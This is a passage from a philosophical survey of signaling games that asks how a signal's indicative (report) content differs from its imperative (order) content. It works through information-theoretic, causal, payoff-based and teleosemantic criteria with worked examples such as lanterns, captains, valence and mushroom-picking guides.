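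The "nearest" equilibrium could be the one that requires the smallest change in behavior or the one that the population would reach soonest, and Birch accepts that where such measures disagree there may be no fact about what the signal means. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) later raised a different problem. *Propositional content in signals* describes a population with three states in which senders use m1 for both s1 and s2. In s3 they use m3 99% of the time and m2 the other 1%. Receivers nearly always answer m1 with a1, and always answer m2 and m3 with a3. The smallest change that produces a separating equilibrium is to reassign the rare signal m2 to s2. Birch's account therefore implies that m2 means "s2", although senders use it only in s3.

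Skyrms and Barrett accept that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries, and they look for content in situations where the sender and receiver have common interests. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. The information in the flash is "mate or predator", which is true whoever sends it. But the sender and receiver have common interests only when the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female. On their account, the flash therefore means that the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female, and it is false when a predator sends it. This fits how biologists talk about deception, but Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that their account does not apply if there is no suitable situation of common interest.

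Isaac, by contrast, holds that a signal means only that certain probabilities have changed. If damp grass smolders without catching fire, the smoke still means that fire has become more likely, which is true. He suggests that real errors could occur if the underlying probabilities shifted over time, so that a signal's content no longer matched them. On this view the vectors need no revision, but an ordinary false alarm is never false. Skyrms and Barrett think that treating human conversation this way would "obliterate useful distinctions", and they seem to be right.

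All of these repairs are about states, but we could extend Birch's to acts. If the nearest signaling system pairs m1 with both s1 and a1, then a sender who uses m1 in s2 makes a false report, and a receiver who responds to m1 with a2 disobeys an order. This would allow for error in the content about acts, which was not possible before. But m1 would have both kinds of content in every signaling system, so allowing for error does not by itself distinguish reports from orders.

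## What the signal carries more information about

When a sender has only one receiver, a successful signal corresponds to one state and one act, so comparing how much information it carries about each can't distinguish reports from orders. Zollman's *Separating directives and assertions* (2011) adds a second receiver with a different task. A signal can then correspond to one state but several acts, or to one act but several states.

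### Two receivers with different jobs

In Zollman's game, which Chen restates, there are two equally likely states and two signals, and each receiver chooses between a1 and a2. The receivers succeed only if they do different acts, and the state determines which of them should do which. The sender can send each receiver a different signal. (Chen's payoff formula rewards the same pair of acts in both states. This appears to be a slip, because the equilibria he goes on to describe succeed only if the receivers swap acts when the state changes.)

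Suppose two captains guard the north and south gates of a town. A lookout can see whether the enemy is approaching from the north (s1) or the south (s2), but the captains can't. The captain at the threatened gate should fight (a1), and the other should lead the townspeople out (a2). The lookout can show each captain one lantern (m1) or two (m2).

One solution is to show both captains the same signal, one lantern for north and two for south. The north captain fights on seeing one lantern and evacuates on seeing two, and the south captain does the reverse. Chen calls this an a-equilibrium, for "assertive". The other solution is to show one lantern to whichever captain should fight and two to whichever should evacuate, so both captains follow the same rule. This is a d-equilibrium, for "directive".

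We can measure what a signal carries by picking one of the captains at random and looking at his lanterns without noting which captain he is. In the a-equilibrium, one lantern raises the probability of s1 from 1/2 to 1, so the signal carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit about the state. But the captain who sees it is equally likely to be the one who fights or the one who evacuates, so the probability of a1 stays at 1/2 and the signal carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits about the act. In the d-equilibrium, the signal carries 1 bit about the act and 0 bits about the state, because one lantern means that this captain will fight, but he could be the north captain in s1 or the south captain in s2.

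| Code | Probability of s1 given m1 | Bits about the state | Probability of a1 given m1 | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same signal to both captains | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| different signals to the captains | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zollman requires perfect information about one side only, so the first code is indicative and the second imperative. His criterion amounts to testing what stays the same when the same signal goes to a different receiver. "The enemy is at the north gate" describes the same situation whichever captain hears it, but calls for different acts from each. "Fight!" calls for the same act from either captain, but an eavesdropper can't learn from it where the enemy is unless he knows who was being addressed.

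This test improves on Lewis's criterion because it applies even when nobody deliberates. The difference between the two codes doesn't come from mistakes, since both always succeed. There are four perfect codes. Each captain can follow a rule of fighting when he sees one lantern or a rule of fighting when he sees two. The lookout must show the captains the same signal if they follow opposite rules, and different signals if they follow the same rule. So two of the codes consist of reports and two of orders, and all four earn the same payoff. Chen points out that none of them contains both kinds of signal.

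Small changes to the setting would favor one kind of code over the other. If the only place to hang lanterns is a tower that both captains can see, they both get the same signal, and only reports will work. If the captains have learned the same rule and don't know which gates they are guarding, only orders will work.

The test also assumes that we can tell when different receivers get the same signal. Suppose the north captain watches for lanterns while the south captain listens for bells. We could label one ring of the bell m1, to match one lantern, or we could label it m2. Changing the label turns an a-equilibrium into a d-equilibrium, although the lookout and the captains behave exactly as before. When any animal in a group may hear a single call, there is a physical basis for saying that two receivers got the same signal, but there may be no such basis when each receiver has a private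 channel.

### Back to one receiver

Without the south captain, the north captain sees and does exactly what he did under both codes, but the game is the basic one again, and his signal identifies both the state and the act. By Zollman's test, that signal is neither a report nor an order.

It is a little strange that a signal to the north captain becomes an order because of what the lookout shows someone else. The north captain couldn't tell from his own experience which code the town was using. A defender of the test can reply that meaning belongs to a code rather than to a single use of it. We need to see a word in several settings to learn what it means, and having two captains lets us see the code used in two settings.

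One receiver could also provide two settings. Suppose a single captain moves between the gates and knows where he is, but the lookout doesn't. The lookout can only show where the enemy is and let the captain decide whether to fight, because that depends on which gate the captain is guarding. If the captain is at each gate half the time, one lantern carries 1 bit about the state and none about the act, as it did in the a-equilibrium.

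Steinert-Threlkeld, Schlenker and Chemla (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Referential and general calls in primate semantics*. If a sender's signals reveal everything the sender knows, and the sender knows everything the receiver knows, then the signal determines the act. So signals that reveal everything the sender knows can leave the act open only if the receiver knows something the sender doesn't.

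Because of this result, they disagree with Zollman about how much the number of players matters. They report that Zollman considers a two-person version of his game "essentially equivalent" to the three-person version, with assertions in both. On their analysis the games differ, because we can treat the signals as instructions in only one of them. The example of the captains shows how such a difference could arise. The lookout who sees everything can determine what both captains will do, even when he shows them the same lantern, since that lantern always leads to the same pair of acts. But he can't determine what the captain who moves between gates will do. By Zollman's measure both lanterns are reports, but we could describe the lantern for the two captains as a plan for the pair.

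### Predicting an act and causing it

Suppose the lookout in the d-equilibrium records every lantern in a logbook. Someone who reads "one lantern" can predict that the captain who saw the lantern will fight, so the entry carries 1 bit of information about the act. Without the captain's name, it carries none about the state. Zollman's test therefore classifies the entry as an order, even though no captain reads it.

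Calcott and colleagues, who raised this problem with their idle copy of a signal, distinguish the information that a signal carries about an act from the information that flows from the signal to the act. To measure flow, we intervene. We hold the state fixed, set the signal by hand to each of its values as often as it normally takes them, and record what the receiver does. Then we average over the states:

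average control = Σ P(s) Σ P(m) Σ P(a | do m, s) log₂ [P(a | do m, s) / P(a | s)]

The sums run over states s, signals m and acts a. "Do m" means we have set the signal to m ourselves, and P(a | s) is how often the receiver does a in state s while we vary the signal. A logbook entry scores 0, because altering it changes nobody's behavior.

The two measures can also differ when every signal has a use. In one of Calcott and colleagues' examples, a simple organism responds to a cue by sending the same on-or-off message through two channels, A and B. Whether a second cue is present determines which channel's message gets through. If the first cue is present half the time, each channel carries 1 bit of information about the act. But if B's message gets through 99% of the time, B's average control is 0.99 bits and A's is 0.01 bits.

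In another example, both channels get through and the organism acts if either is on. Each channel then has 0.5 bits of control. When the cue is present, turning off one channel makes no difference because the other is still on. When the cue is absent, turning on either channel makes the organism act.

Calcott and colleagues point out that a signal can represent a state just by being correlated with it, but can explain the organism's response only if it causes the act. This suggests using the causal measure for the act. A signal would then count as an order only if it controlled what the receiver does, rather than just predicting it.

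However, causal control doesn't by itself separate orders from reports. If a prankster swaps the north captain's lanterns, the captain does the wrong thing under either code, so the signal has 1 bit of control over him in both. The difference appears only if we again ignore which captain receives the signal. Setting a randomly chosen captain's signal to one lantern makes him fight with probability 1 under the code of orders and 1/2 under the code of reports. So the causal version excludes idle copies, but it still needs Zollman's comparison across receivers.

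### Pain and pleasure

Martínez and Klein's *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016) applies the comparison to signals inside a body. A sprain, a fracture and an infection can all make an ankle hurt, and in each case it is sensible to keep weight off it. If pain works like this, it reveals less about the damage than about what to do, and so resembles an order more than a report. (This assumes that parts of one organism can be sender and receiver, which some philosophers dispute.)

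*The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina 2026) extends the argument to valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state such as enjoying food or having a backache. Martínez and Barlassina defend imperativism, the view that a pleasant state has a content like "Get more of this!" and an unpleasant one "Get less of this!". The rival view, evaluativism, is that these states represent something as good or bad, so an unpleasant feeling is a kind of report and can be mistaken.

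Martínez and Barlassina use two principles to decide between the views. The Informational Asymmetry Principle compares how much a mental state reduces uncertainty about its source (usually the world) and about its destination (usually behavior). A state that is more informative about the world has only indicative content, one that is more informative about behavior has only imperative content, and one that is equally informative about both has both contents, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu signs.

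Unlike Zollman's definition, the new principle doesn't require perfect information. If the lookout in the a-equilibrium mistakes the gate one time in ten, his signals carry only 0.53 bits about the state. They would no longer count as reports under Zollman's definition, but they would under the new principle, because they still carry no information about the act.

The Processing Stage Principle classifies a state by where it occurs between the senses and behavior. Seeing a tree happens near the senses and leaves open what you will do about it, so Martínez and Barlassina call it indicative. They call a motor command to move your right hand imperative because it comes just before the movement. They expect the two principles to agree because the brain has usually lost much of the detail about the world by the time it has combined what it senses with its needs and goals. They treat both principles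 as fallible evidence, not as definitions.

Martínez and Barlassina's main example comes from a 1976 experiment by Mower on how pleasant different temperatures feel. Participants found warmth pleasant when they were cold and unpleasant when they were hot, and the reverse was true of coolness. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that pleasantness carries almost no information about the temperature of either the surroundings or the body. They then cite research on how people and animals regulate their temperature, in which these feelings strongly affect behavior.

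The argument is easier to check in a simplified case where we can calculate the information in bits, which they don't do. Suppose the body and the surroundings are each equally likely to be hot or cold, and a person feels pleasure when they differ. If we know only that someone feels pleasure, the body is still equally likely to be hot or cold, and so are the surroundings, so the feeling carries 0 bits about either one. But it reduces four equally likely combinations to two, so it carries 1 bit about the combination. If pleasure makes the person stay and displeasure makes them move, it also carries 1 bit about the act. The asymmetry therefore appears when we compare the act with each temperature separately, but not when we compare it with both together.

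An evaluativist can say that the feeling represents the combination of body temperature and surrounding temperature as good for the body. Martínez and Barlassina reply that this would be a disjunctive property, "cold body and warm surroundings, or hot body and cool surroundings", and that cognition generally represents unified things. This reply is not very convincing, because "the surroundings are bringing the body back toward its normal temperature" describes both cases and isn't an arbitrary list.

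The acts are no more unified than the temperatures. Someone who feels unpleasantly cold may put on a coat, close a window or walk into the sun. Martínez and Barlassina count these as a single kind of behavior, getting less of the cold. They rely on this when they answer the objection that a command should show up in the brain's motor cortex. They reply that "Get less of this!" specifies what to do but not how. That seems reasonable, but if many different movements can count as one act, many different temperatures should be able to count as one state.

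Martínez and Barlassina's example from decision-making has a similar difficulty. A hungry person imagines eating an apple, which feels worth +5, and drinking water, which feels worth +1, and chooses the apple. When the person is thirsty instead, the values are −1 and +10, and they choose the water. Martínez and Barlassina say that valence in such models carries perfect information about behavior, but this is true only of the two feelings together. A feeling of +5 leads to eating the apple if the alternative is worth +1, but it wouldn't if the alternative were worth +10.

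In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, partly by challenging the causal link between feeling and action. When you meet a bear, your brain appraises it as dangerous. Carruthers argues that this appraisal directly produces the urge to flee and separately produces the unpleasant feeling. If so, the feeling could carry a lot of information about your flight without controlling it, like an entry in the lookout's logbook. To test whether the feeling controls your flight, we would need to hold the appraisal fixed and change only the feeling.

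Carruthers accepts that valence affects action by influencing decisions, with people imagining their options and generally choosing the one that feels best. He thinks this choice could be a competition between estimates of value or between commands, and that neither description has a clear advantage. Martínez and Barlassina disagree, arguing that if the pleasure of drinking coffee only indicated something about the coffee, you would need a further desire before you drank more, whereas a command motivates you directly.

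Carruthers also argues that valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for an organism's survival and reproduction, and that this explains why decision-making and learning came to depend on it. He concludes that an imperativist should at least accept that valence also has indicative content. Martínez and Barlassina reply that valence depends on too many internal factors, such as appetite, goals and attitudes to risk, to carry much information about the world. A person might choose an apple over water because the apple looks delicious, or because the water looks worse. But those factors help determine what is good for the person at that moment, so they don't show that valence carries no information about what is good for the person.

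### The problem of grain

Whether pleasantness seemed informative about the world depended on how we divided the world up. The same problem arises in the simplest signaling games.

Suppose the British can take any of eight equally likely routes, four by land and four by sea. The sexton hangs one lantern for any land route and two for any sea route, and Revere raises the matching defense. The state is the route, which has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Either signal leaves four possible routes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the state. It also carries 1 bit about the act, because the two defenses are equally likely and the signal determines which one Revere uses. The signal therefore removes a third of the uncertainty about the state and all of the uncertainty about the act.

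By Zollman's criterion, the lanterns are orders. But we could just as well say that there are two states, "by land" and "by sea". The lanterns then remove all the uncertainty about the state as well as the act, so they are neutral, even though neither man has changed what he does.

We can also get the opposite result by dividing up the acts. Suppose Revere can carry out each defense in four ways, picking one at random. There are now two states and eight acts. The lanterns remove all the uncertainty about the state but only a third of the uncertainty about the act, so they become reports.

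| States | Acts | Share of uncertainty about states removed | Share of uncertainty about acts removed | Verdict by Zollman's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 routes | 2 defenses | 1/3 | all | imperative |
| land or sea | 2 defenses | all | all | neither |
| land or sea | 8 ways of defending | all | 1/3 | indicative |
| 8 routes | 8 ways of defending | 1/3 | 1/3 | neither |

One might avoid this by comparing bits instead of shares, as the Informational Asymmetry Principle does. The signal carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act in every row, so the verdict is always "both". This is more stable, but it creates another problem. The information a signal carries about the state is the signal's own entropy minus whatever uncertainty about the signal remains once we know the state:

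I(M; S) = H(M) − H(M | S)

If the sender always sends the same signal in a given state, H(M | S) is 0, so the signal carries H(M) bits about the state. It can't carry more than H(M) bits about anything, including the act. By this measure, such a sender can never give an order, even if it uses one signal for many states.

For a signal to carry more bits about the act than about the state, it must depend partly on something we haven't counted as part of the state. In Zollman's d-equilibrium, the signal also depends on which captain receives it. In the temperature experiment, pleasantness seems to carry more information about behavior than about the state when we count only the surroundings as the state. If we also count body temperature, and the two together determine the feeling, the asymmetry disappears. The same is true of appetite if we include hunger, goals and past learning. Martínez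 and Barlassina could fairly reply that goals aren't part of the world that the senses represent, but the answer then depends on where we draw that boundary.

Zollman's own game can also be redescribed. In the d-equilibrium, one lantern doesn't determine whether the enemy is in the north or the south, but it always goes to the captain whose gate is under attack. If the state is "the enemy is at your gate", the signal fixes it. In the a-equilibrium, if the act is "do your part in the plan for a northern attack", one lantern fixes that act for both captains. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues block redescriptions of acts like this one by counting only "physiologically simple" actions and excluding conditional instructions and those that depend on who is being addressed. This restriction is sensible, but the comparison needs a matching one for states.

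Martínez and Barlassina suggest that the relevant uncertainty is that of the mechanism that uses the signal, given the information it has. For Revere, who needs to know only whether to prepare for a land or a sea attack, there are two states, and the lanterns are neutral. If we instead count the states that the sexton can tell apart, there may be eight, and the lanterns are orders.

The sexton's view has some merit, because he groups the eight routes by the defense they require so that Revere doesn't have to. This grouping is a form of deliberation on Huttegger's broad definition. But suppose another sexton has worse eyesight and can see only whether the British are marching or in boats. He would hang the same lanterns on the same nights, and Revere would respond in the same way. If we count the states that the sender can tell apart, the first sexton's lanterns are orders and the second's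 are neutral, even if Revere never noticed the change of sexton.

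## What payoffs keep the signal in use

Replacing the sexton changed how the lanterns were classified, although Revere and the British behaved as before. One way to avoid such results is to count only the correlations that make a signal worth using. Suppose it rains on exactly the nights when the British come by land. One lantern then carries as much information about the rain as about the route, but Revere keeps responding to it because of the route.

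Shea and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called functional content. They offer it alongside informational content, which they define as the list of each state's probability given the signal. A signal has functional content only if a selection process such as evolution or learning is keeping the players at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to it than to at least one other signal.

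### The recipe

Functional content is a list of numbers, one for each state, that add up to 1. Each number measures how much that state helps keep the signal in use. If an alarm call is mostly useful against snakes but gives some protection against wild dogs, both states get a number above zero, and the number for the snake state is larger.

To find the shares, start with what each player would earn on average if there were no signals and the receiver always did whichever single act served it best. This is the player's baseline. Then take a signal m and ask, for each state, whether both players do better than their baselines when the receiver responds to m in that state. If either of them doesn't, the state gets 0. If both do, take the smaller of their two gains, which measures how far their interests overlap. Multiply it by the probability of the state given m, because a benefit that rarely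 accompanies the signal does little to support it. In symbols, a state s that passes the test gets

x(s) = P(s | m) × Σ P(a | m) × min[v_R(a, s) − b_R, v_S(a, s) − b_S]

The sum runs over acts a, v_R and v_S are the receiver's and sender's payoffs, and b_R and b_S are their baselines. Dividing each x(s) by the total for all states gives the functional content. (If senders and receivers belong to separate populations, we first rescale the payoffs so that each side's maximum is 1.)

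In the basic game, the baseline payoff is 1/2. When the state is s1 and the receiver responds to m1 with a1, each player earns 1, which is 1/2 more than the baseline. The functional content of m1 is (1, 0), the same as its informational content.

Informational and functional content differ when the receiver's response doesn't suit every state in which the sender uses the signal. Suppose there are three equally likely states, each with a different right act, and a population has settled into using m1 for both s1 and s2. The baseline success rate is 1/3. If receivers answer m1 with a1 60% of the time and a2 40% of the time, the success rates in s1 and s2 exceed the baseline by 0.27 and 0.07, so the functional content is (0.8, 0.2, 0). If they do a1 80% of the time and a2 20% of the time, the success rate in s2 falls below the baseline. The functional content is then (1, 0, 0), or "s1", although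 the informational content is still (0.5, 0.5, 0).

So m1 is false whenever the sender uses it in s2. Shea and colleagues overlook this when they describe a later example, about deception, as their first in which a signal is sometimes false. The present example involves no deception, because the players have identical interests.

### A false signal that deceives

In the deception example, which Shea and colleagues adapt from work by Zollman and others, males display to females. Males always prefer to mate, but females prefer to mate only with high-quality males. The male's payoff comes first in each cell:

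| Male | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| high quality | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| low quality | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending signal m1 lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Sending signal m2 does not change either male's payoff. In the equilibrium studied, high-quality males always send m1 and low-quality males sometimes do. Females accept half of the males who send m1 and refuse every male who sends m2.

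Nobody gains by changing strategy. A low-quality male who sends m1 mates half the time, so he earns 1.5 on average, minus the signal's cost of 1/2. That leaves 1, the same as he would earn from m2. A high-quality male earns 1.25 from m1, so he prefers it. A female who accepts a male that sends m1 gets either 2 or 0. Her average equals the 1 she would get by refusing only if half of the m1 signals come from high-quality males. If one male in four is of high quality, for example, low-quality males must send m1 a third of the time.

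The informational content of m1 is therefore (0.5, 0.5). It rules out neither kind of male, so on Skyrms's account it can't be false. To find its functional content, we need the baseline. Fewer than half of the males are of high quality, so without signals a female would do best to refuse them all, and both parties would earn 1. When a high-quality male sends m1, both average 1.5 (1.25 for the male after the signaling cost), which is above the baseline. When a low-quality male sends it, the female averages only 0.5. The functional content is therefore (1, 0), or "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it.

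Shea and colleagues count it as deception if the female then mates with him, and as attempted deception if she refuses. They contrast this with a case that Skyrms calls deceptive, in which a sender uses one signal for two states because the receiver would do something less favorable to the sender if it could tell the states apart. The receiver's response to that signal gives it a payoff of 8 in both states, above its baseline of about 6.7. The signal's functional content covers both states and is always true, so the sender is only withholding information. This distinction matches how people ordinarily talk about lying, and informational content alone isn't enough to draw it.

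The female, however, earns exactly 1 averaged over all males, so she would do as well by ignoring every signal. Her losses from accepting low-quality males who send m1 cancel her gains from accepting high-quality males who send it, but functional content includes only the gains.

### Where the measure breaks down

Shea and colleagues acknowledge two problems. One arises when signals reduce payoffs so much that both players would be better off without them. Bergstrom and Lachmann found equilibria of this kind, in which the sender uses a different signal for each state but no state gives both players more than their baseline payoffs. These signals have no functional content even though they guide the receiver's acts. Shea and colleagues don't decide whether to accept this result or to compare the equilibrium with nearby behavior that is worse for both players.

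The other problem arises when the players benefit in different states. In an example suggested by a referee, there are four equally likely states, and a safe act pays both players 2 in all of them. The sender uses one signal for s1 and s2. The receiver's response pays the sender 5 and the receiver 0 in s1, and the reverse in s2. Both players average 2.5 when they use the signal, so it beats the safe act, but they never both benefit in the same state, so the shared functional content is undefined. We could give the players separate contents, "s1" for the sender and "s2" for the receiver, or treat "s1 or s2" as a single state. But Shea and colleagues have no rule for merging states that wouldn't also make every vague signal perfectly precise.

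The baseline also causes a problem for even simple warnings. Suppose a leopard is nearby one day in ten. On safe days, monkeys get a payoff of 10 from feeding and 6 from hiding. On leopard days, they get 0 from feeding and 5 from hiding. Without signals they should always feed, for an average of 9. An alarm call that makes them hide on leopard days raises the average to 9.5. But hiding from a leopard yields only 5, which is below the baseline of 9, so the alarm call has no functional content.

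If we add 5 to both payoffs on leopard days, the payoff for hiding is 10 and the baseline rises only to 9.5, so the call now means "leopard". But hiding is still better than feeding by the same amount, so nobody's incentives have changed. A measure of what keeps signals in use shouldn't depend on how bad leopard days are in general. We could instead compare each payoff with the one the monkeys would have received in the same state without signals, but this fails in the basic game. If the receiver's default act is a1, then m1 doesn't improve on it and loses its content.

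### From states to acts

Shea and colleagues assign functional content only over states. They mention in a footnote that Huttegger's and Zollman's work on indicatives and imperatives might lead to a different version, but they don't develop one.

Teleosemantics, which explains content by biological or learned function, accounts for both indicative and imperative content. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, applies this approach to signs that both describe and direct. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates it with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches so that other beavers hide. The splash's descriptive content is danger, the condition that explains why hiding has been useful. Its imperative content is hiding, the effect the splash is supposed to have on other beavers.

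Artiga argues that on these definitions every sign must have both contents. A sign needs a receiver that it is supposed to affect, which gives it imperative content, and a condition that explains why the effect is useful, which gives it descriptive content. This conclusion conflicts with the view of Millikan and her followers that some human thoughts and sentences only describe or only direct. It also removes a major reason for accepting signs with double content, that they might explain where pure orders came from.

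One reply is that a sign stops being an order once it is no longer tied to a particular response. Artiga imagines that some beavers hide when they hear the splash, some flee, some defend the burrow and some stop to think. Even then, he says, we can identify danger as the descriptive content only by asking what made this set of responses useful, so there is still a set of effects that the splash is supposed to have. The reply could at most explain pure reports, since any order would still depend on some condition that made obeying it worthwhile.

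In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga recommends using signaling games to formulate theories of this kind. We can also use these games to test his conclusion. None of these writers proposes an act version of functional content, so the one here is only an illustration. For each act that the receiver does in response to m, we average each player's payoff over the states in which the sender uses m and subtract the baselines. If both players gain, we weight the smaller gain by how often the receiver does the act, then normalize as before.

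The last column of the table shows another method, which counts a combination of state and act only if both players beat their baselines in that combination.

| Signal | Content over states | Illustrative content over acts | Combinations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 in the basic game | s1 | do a1 | s1 with a1 |
| costly male display | high quality | none | high quality with mating |
| signal that benefits the players in different states | none | do the act in use | none |

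One payoff table seems at first to produce both a pure report and a pure order. The male display has content only over states, because a female who mates with males that send m1 earns only 1 on average, the same as her baseline. The third signal has content only over acts, because the players agree on the response but benefit from it in different states.

But these differences come from what we average over before comparing payoffs with the baseline. When we count combinations of a state and an act, every success involves one of each, so a signal gets both kinds of content or neither. This supports Artiga's argument. The two contents can still differ in how specific they are. In Zollman's game, a signal's successes are divided between two acts under the code of reports and between two states under the code of orders. But every success there is worth the same, so the payoffs add nothing to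 his comparison of probabilities.

Payoffs help account for disobedience, which Skyrms's act vectors couldn't represent. Counting combinations gives the male display two meanings, "high quality" as a report and "mate" as an order. A female who refuses disobeys the order, even though refusing is part of females' equilibrium behavior. If the male is of low quality, the report is a lie, and she does better to disobey the order.

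### Producing a condition or relying on it

To tell reports from orders, we need to know how a signal contributes to success as well as when success occurs. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), asks whether a signal helps by bringing a condition about or by coinciding with one that holds for some other reason. He considers outcomes that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilized. A signal has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps to explain how the system achieves such outcomes. It has the descriptive content "C holds" if C's holding helps to explain this independently of whether the signal produced C. An order is therefore pointless if its condition already holds, whereas a report is useful only if its condition holds or soon will.

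The explanation of why the behavior persists must be direct. A frog that darts its tongue at small black things survives because they are flies. Their being black doesn't feed the frog, so the signal's content concerns flies. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that the choice of explanation depends on the explainer's interests. Shea replies that it depends on what caused the behavior to persist, which is no more a matter of interests than other causes in biology are.

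One sign can pass both tests. A motor command to raise your arm is directive because it produces the movement. But other parts of the motor system respond to the same command by tensing muscles in the legs and trunk, which keeps you balanced only if the arm goes up. For those parts, the command also describes where the arm is about to be. This descriptive content doesn't depend on the command causing the movement, because the adjustment would work equally well if the command merely predicted it.

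The sexton's lantern passes both tests too. It produces the land defense and coincides with a land attack that it didn't produce, and both facts explain why the code works. So the basic signal is neutral by Shea's criterion, as it is for Lewis. But the criterion allows for pure reports and pure orders when signals form a chain. Suppose Revere combines the lanterns with what he knows about the weather, then rings a bell to tell the militia which defense to use. Everyone shares a single payoff. The lantern contributes to it by coinciding with a land attack, and leads to different defenses in different weather, while the bell contributes by producing a particular defense.

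Artiga could answer that the lantern signal's content is still an instruction to do one of the things that suit a land attack. Shea doubts that such a long list of alternatives can explain success. His objection is persuasive if the responses have little in common, but less so here, because "defend against a land attack" describes all of them. This raises the problem of grain again, because the answer depends on how much the alternatives must have in common to count as a single action.

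Shea doesn't require that a system can tell whether its orders have succeeded, or even that it can describe the result it is ordering. Ward (2026) sets a higher standard in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. For her, a directive representation must help to bring about an outcome without being tied to one particular behavior, so that the system can reach the same outcome in different ways as conditions change. When a motor neuron fires, a muscle tends to contract, but she holds that the firing only triggers the contraction and doesn't represent the command "contract".

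By this standard, m1 in the basic game isn't an order, because it only triggers a1. It could become one if Revere had several ways of mounting the land defense and chose among them according to conditions. By Zollman's criterion, those extra ways of responding would instead make m1 a report. Which criterion is right about this case depends on whether we count the defense itself or each way of mounting it as the act. We can't settle this from the payoffs, because they can be the same on either description.

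## When the sender holds the goal and the receiver sees the world

In the basic game, only the sender has the relevant information. In many requests, though, the person asking knows what they want, and the person they ask can see how to get it.

Suppose a red box and a blue box stand side by side. A fair coin toss determines which box the sender wants opened, and only the sender knows the result. A second fair toss determines which box is on the left, which only the receiver can see. The sender says "red" or "blue", and both players get 1 if the receiver opens the box the sender wants and 0 otherwise. They succeed every time if the sender names the color of that box and the receiver opens the box named.

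The word "red" carries 1 bit about the sender's goal. It carries 0 bits about whether the receiver will reach left or right, because the red box is equally likely to be on either side. Yet it fixes which box ends up open. Measured on movements, "red" looks like a report of a wish. Measured on outcomes, it looks like an order. The verdict also depends on what we count as the state:

| State | Act | Bits about the state | Bits about the act | Verdict by Zollman's criterion |
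|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | reach left or right | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | indicative |
| goal | open red or blue | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | neither |
| positions | reach left or right | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | neither |
| positions | open red or blue | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | imperative |
| goal and positions | reach left or right | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | neither |
| goal and positions | open red or blue | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | imperative |

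The word carries 0 bits of information about the receiver's movement, but it still affects that movement. By Calcott and colleagues' causal measure, it has 1 bit of control, because changing "red" to "blue" while the boxes stay in place always makes the receiver reach the other way.

### Is a goal a state?

Formally, a goal counts as a state, since chance sets it and the best act depends on it. An ordinary fact could take its place. Suppose one box contains food, only the sender knows that box's color, and both players want the receiver to find the food. Every probability and payoff is the same as before, but now "red" seems to mean that the food is in the red box. A test that uses only probabilities and payoffs therefore can't classify one of these signals as a report and the other as an order.

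A new sender with different tastes may want a different box, but the food stays where it is. This difference between goals and the food's location is a reason to leave goals out of the list of states, which would make "red" an order. But a receiver trying to please the sender needs to know what the sender wants, just as a hungry receiver needs to know where the food is.

Lewis's criterion seems to make "red" a report, because the sender follows a simple rule and the receiver has to work out which way to reach. Chen reaches the same verdict by counting a message as indicative if the receiver must also consult something that only the receiver can see. But people who hear "Close the door" usually have to look for the door, so if looking counts as deciding, hardly any human orders are imperative. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) offers a solution by treating discretion as a matter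 of degree, so that a signal is more imperative the more discretion the sender has compared with the receiver. Glancing at two boxes involves very little discretion, so "red" would be only slightly indicative.

Private goals are common outside philosophy. A begging chick may know better than its parent how hungry it is. In the image game of *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), only the artificial speaker knows which picture the listener should pick.

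### Instructions and descriptions

Only one code works in the two-box game, so neither player can choose between telling and ordering. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which the sender, a guide advising a mushroom picker, does have this choice. A mushroom's value is the sum of a color value (+2 for green, 0 for red, −2 for blue) and a pattern value (+1 for spotted, 0 for solid, −1 for striped). The guide knows these values and can see the picker's first patch, which contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom. The picker starts out knowing none of the values and may go on to other patches that the guide can't see.

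The guide can give an instruction, which names one kind of mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature. A picker who takes an instruction literally picks that kind if it is there and otherwise picks at random. The guide chooses the utterance with the highest average reward over H patches, where H is the "horizon":

U = (1/H) × reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

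For example, suppose the first patch has a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (0) and a blue spotted one (−1). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the picker always takes the mushroom that seems best and breaks ties at random.

| Utterance | Present patch | Future patches | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the red spotted one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
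| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is perfect in the present patch, but red spotted mushrooms appear in only a third of future patches. The fact about green mushrooms doesn't help in the present patch but is the most useful in later ones. As H grows, the best utterance therefore changes from the instruction to the fact about blue mushrooms, and then to the fact about green ones. Sumers and colleagues' simulations, which use a slightly noisy picker, show the same progression.

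They then asked people to play the guide. After they excluded those who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 participants remained. Each advised 28 tourists, who had zero, one or three unknown patches ahead of them. Participants chose utterances from menus and never saw what the tourists did. They favored instructions when there were no unknown patches ahead and descriptions when there were, and 96 of the 99 used both.

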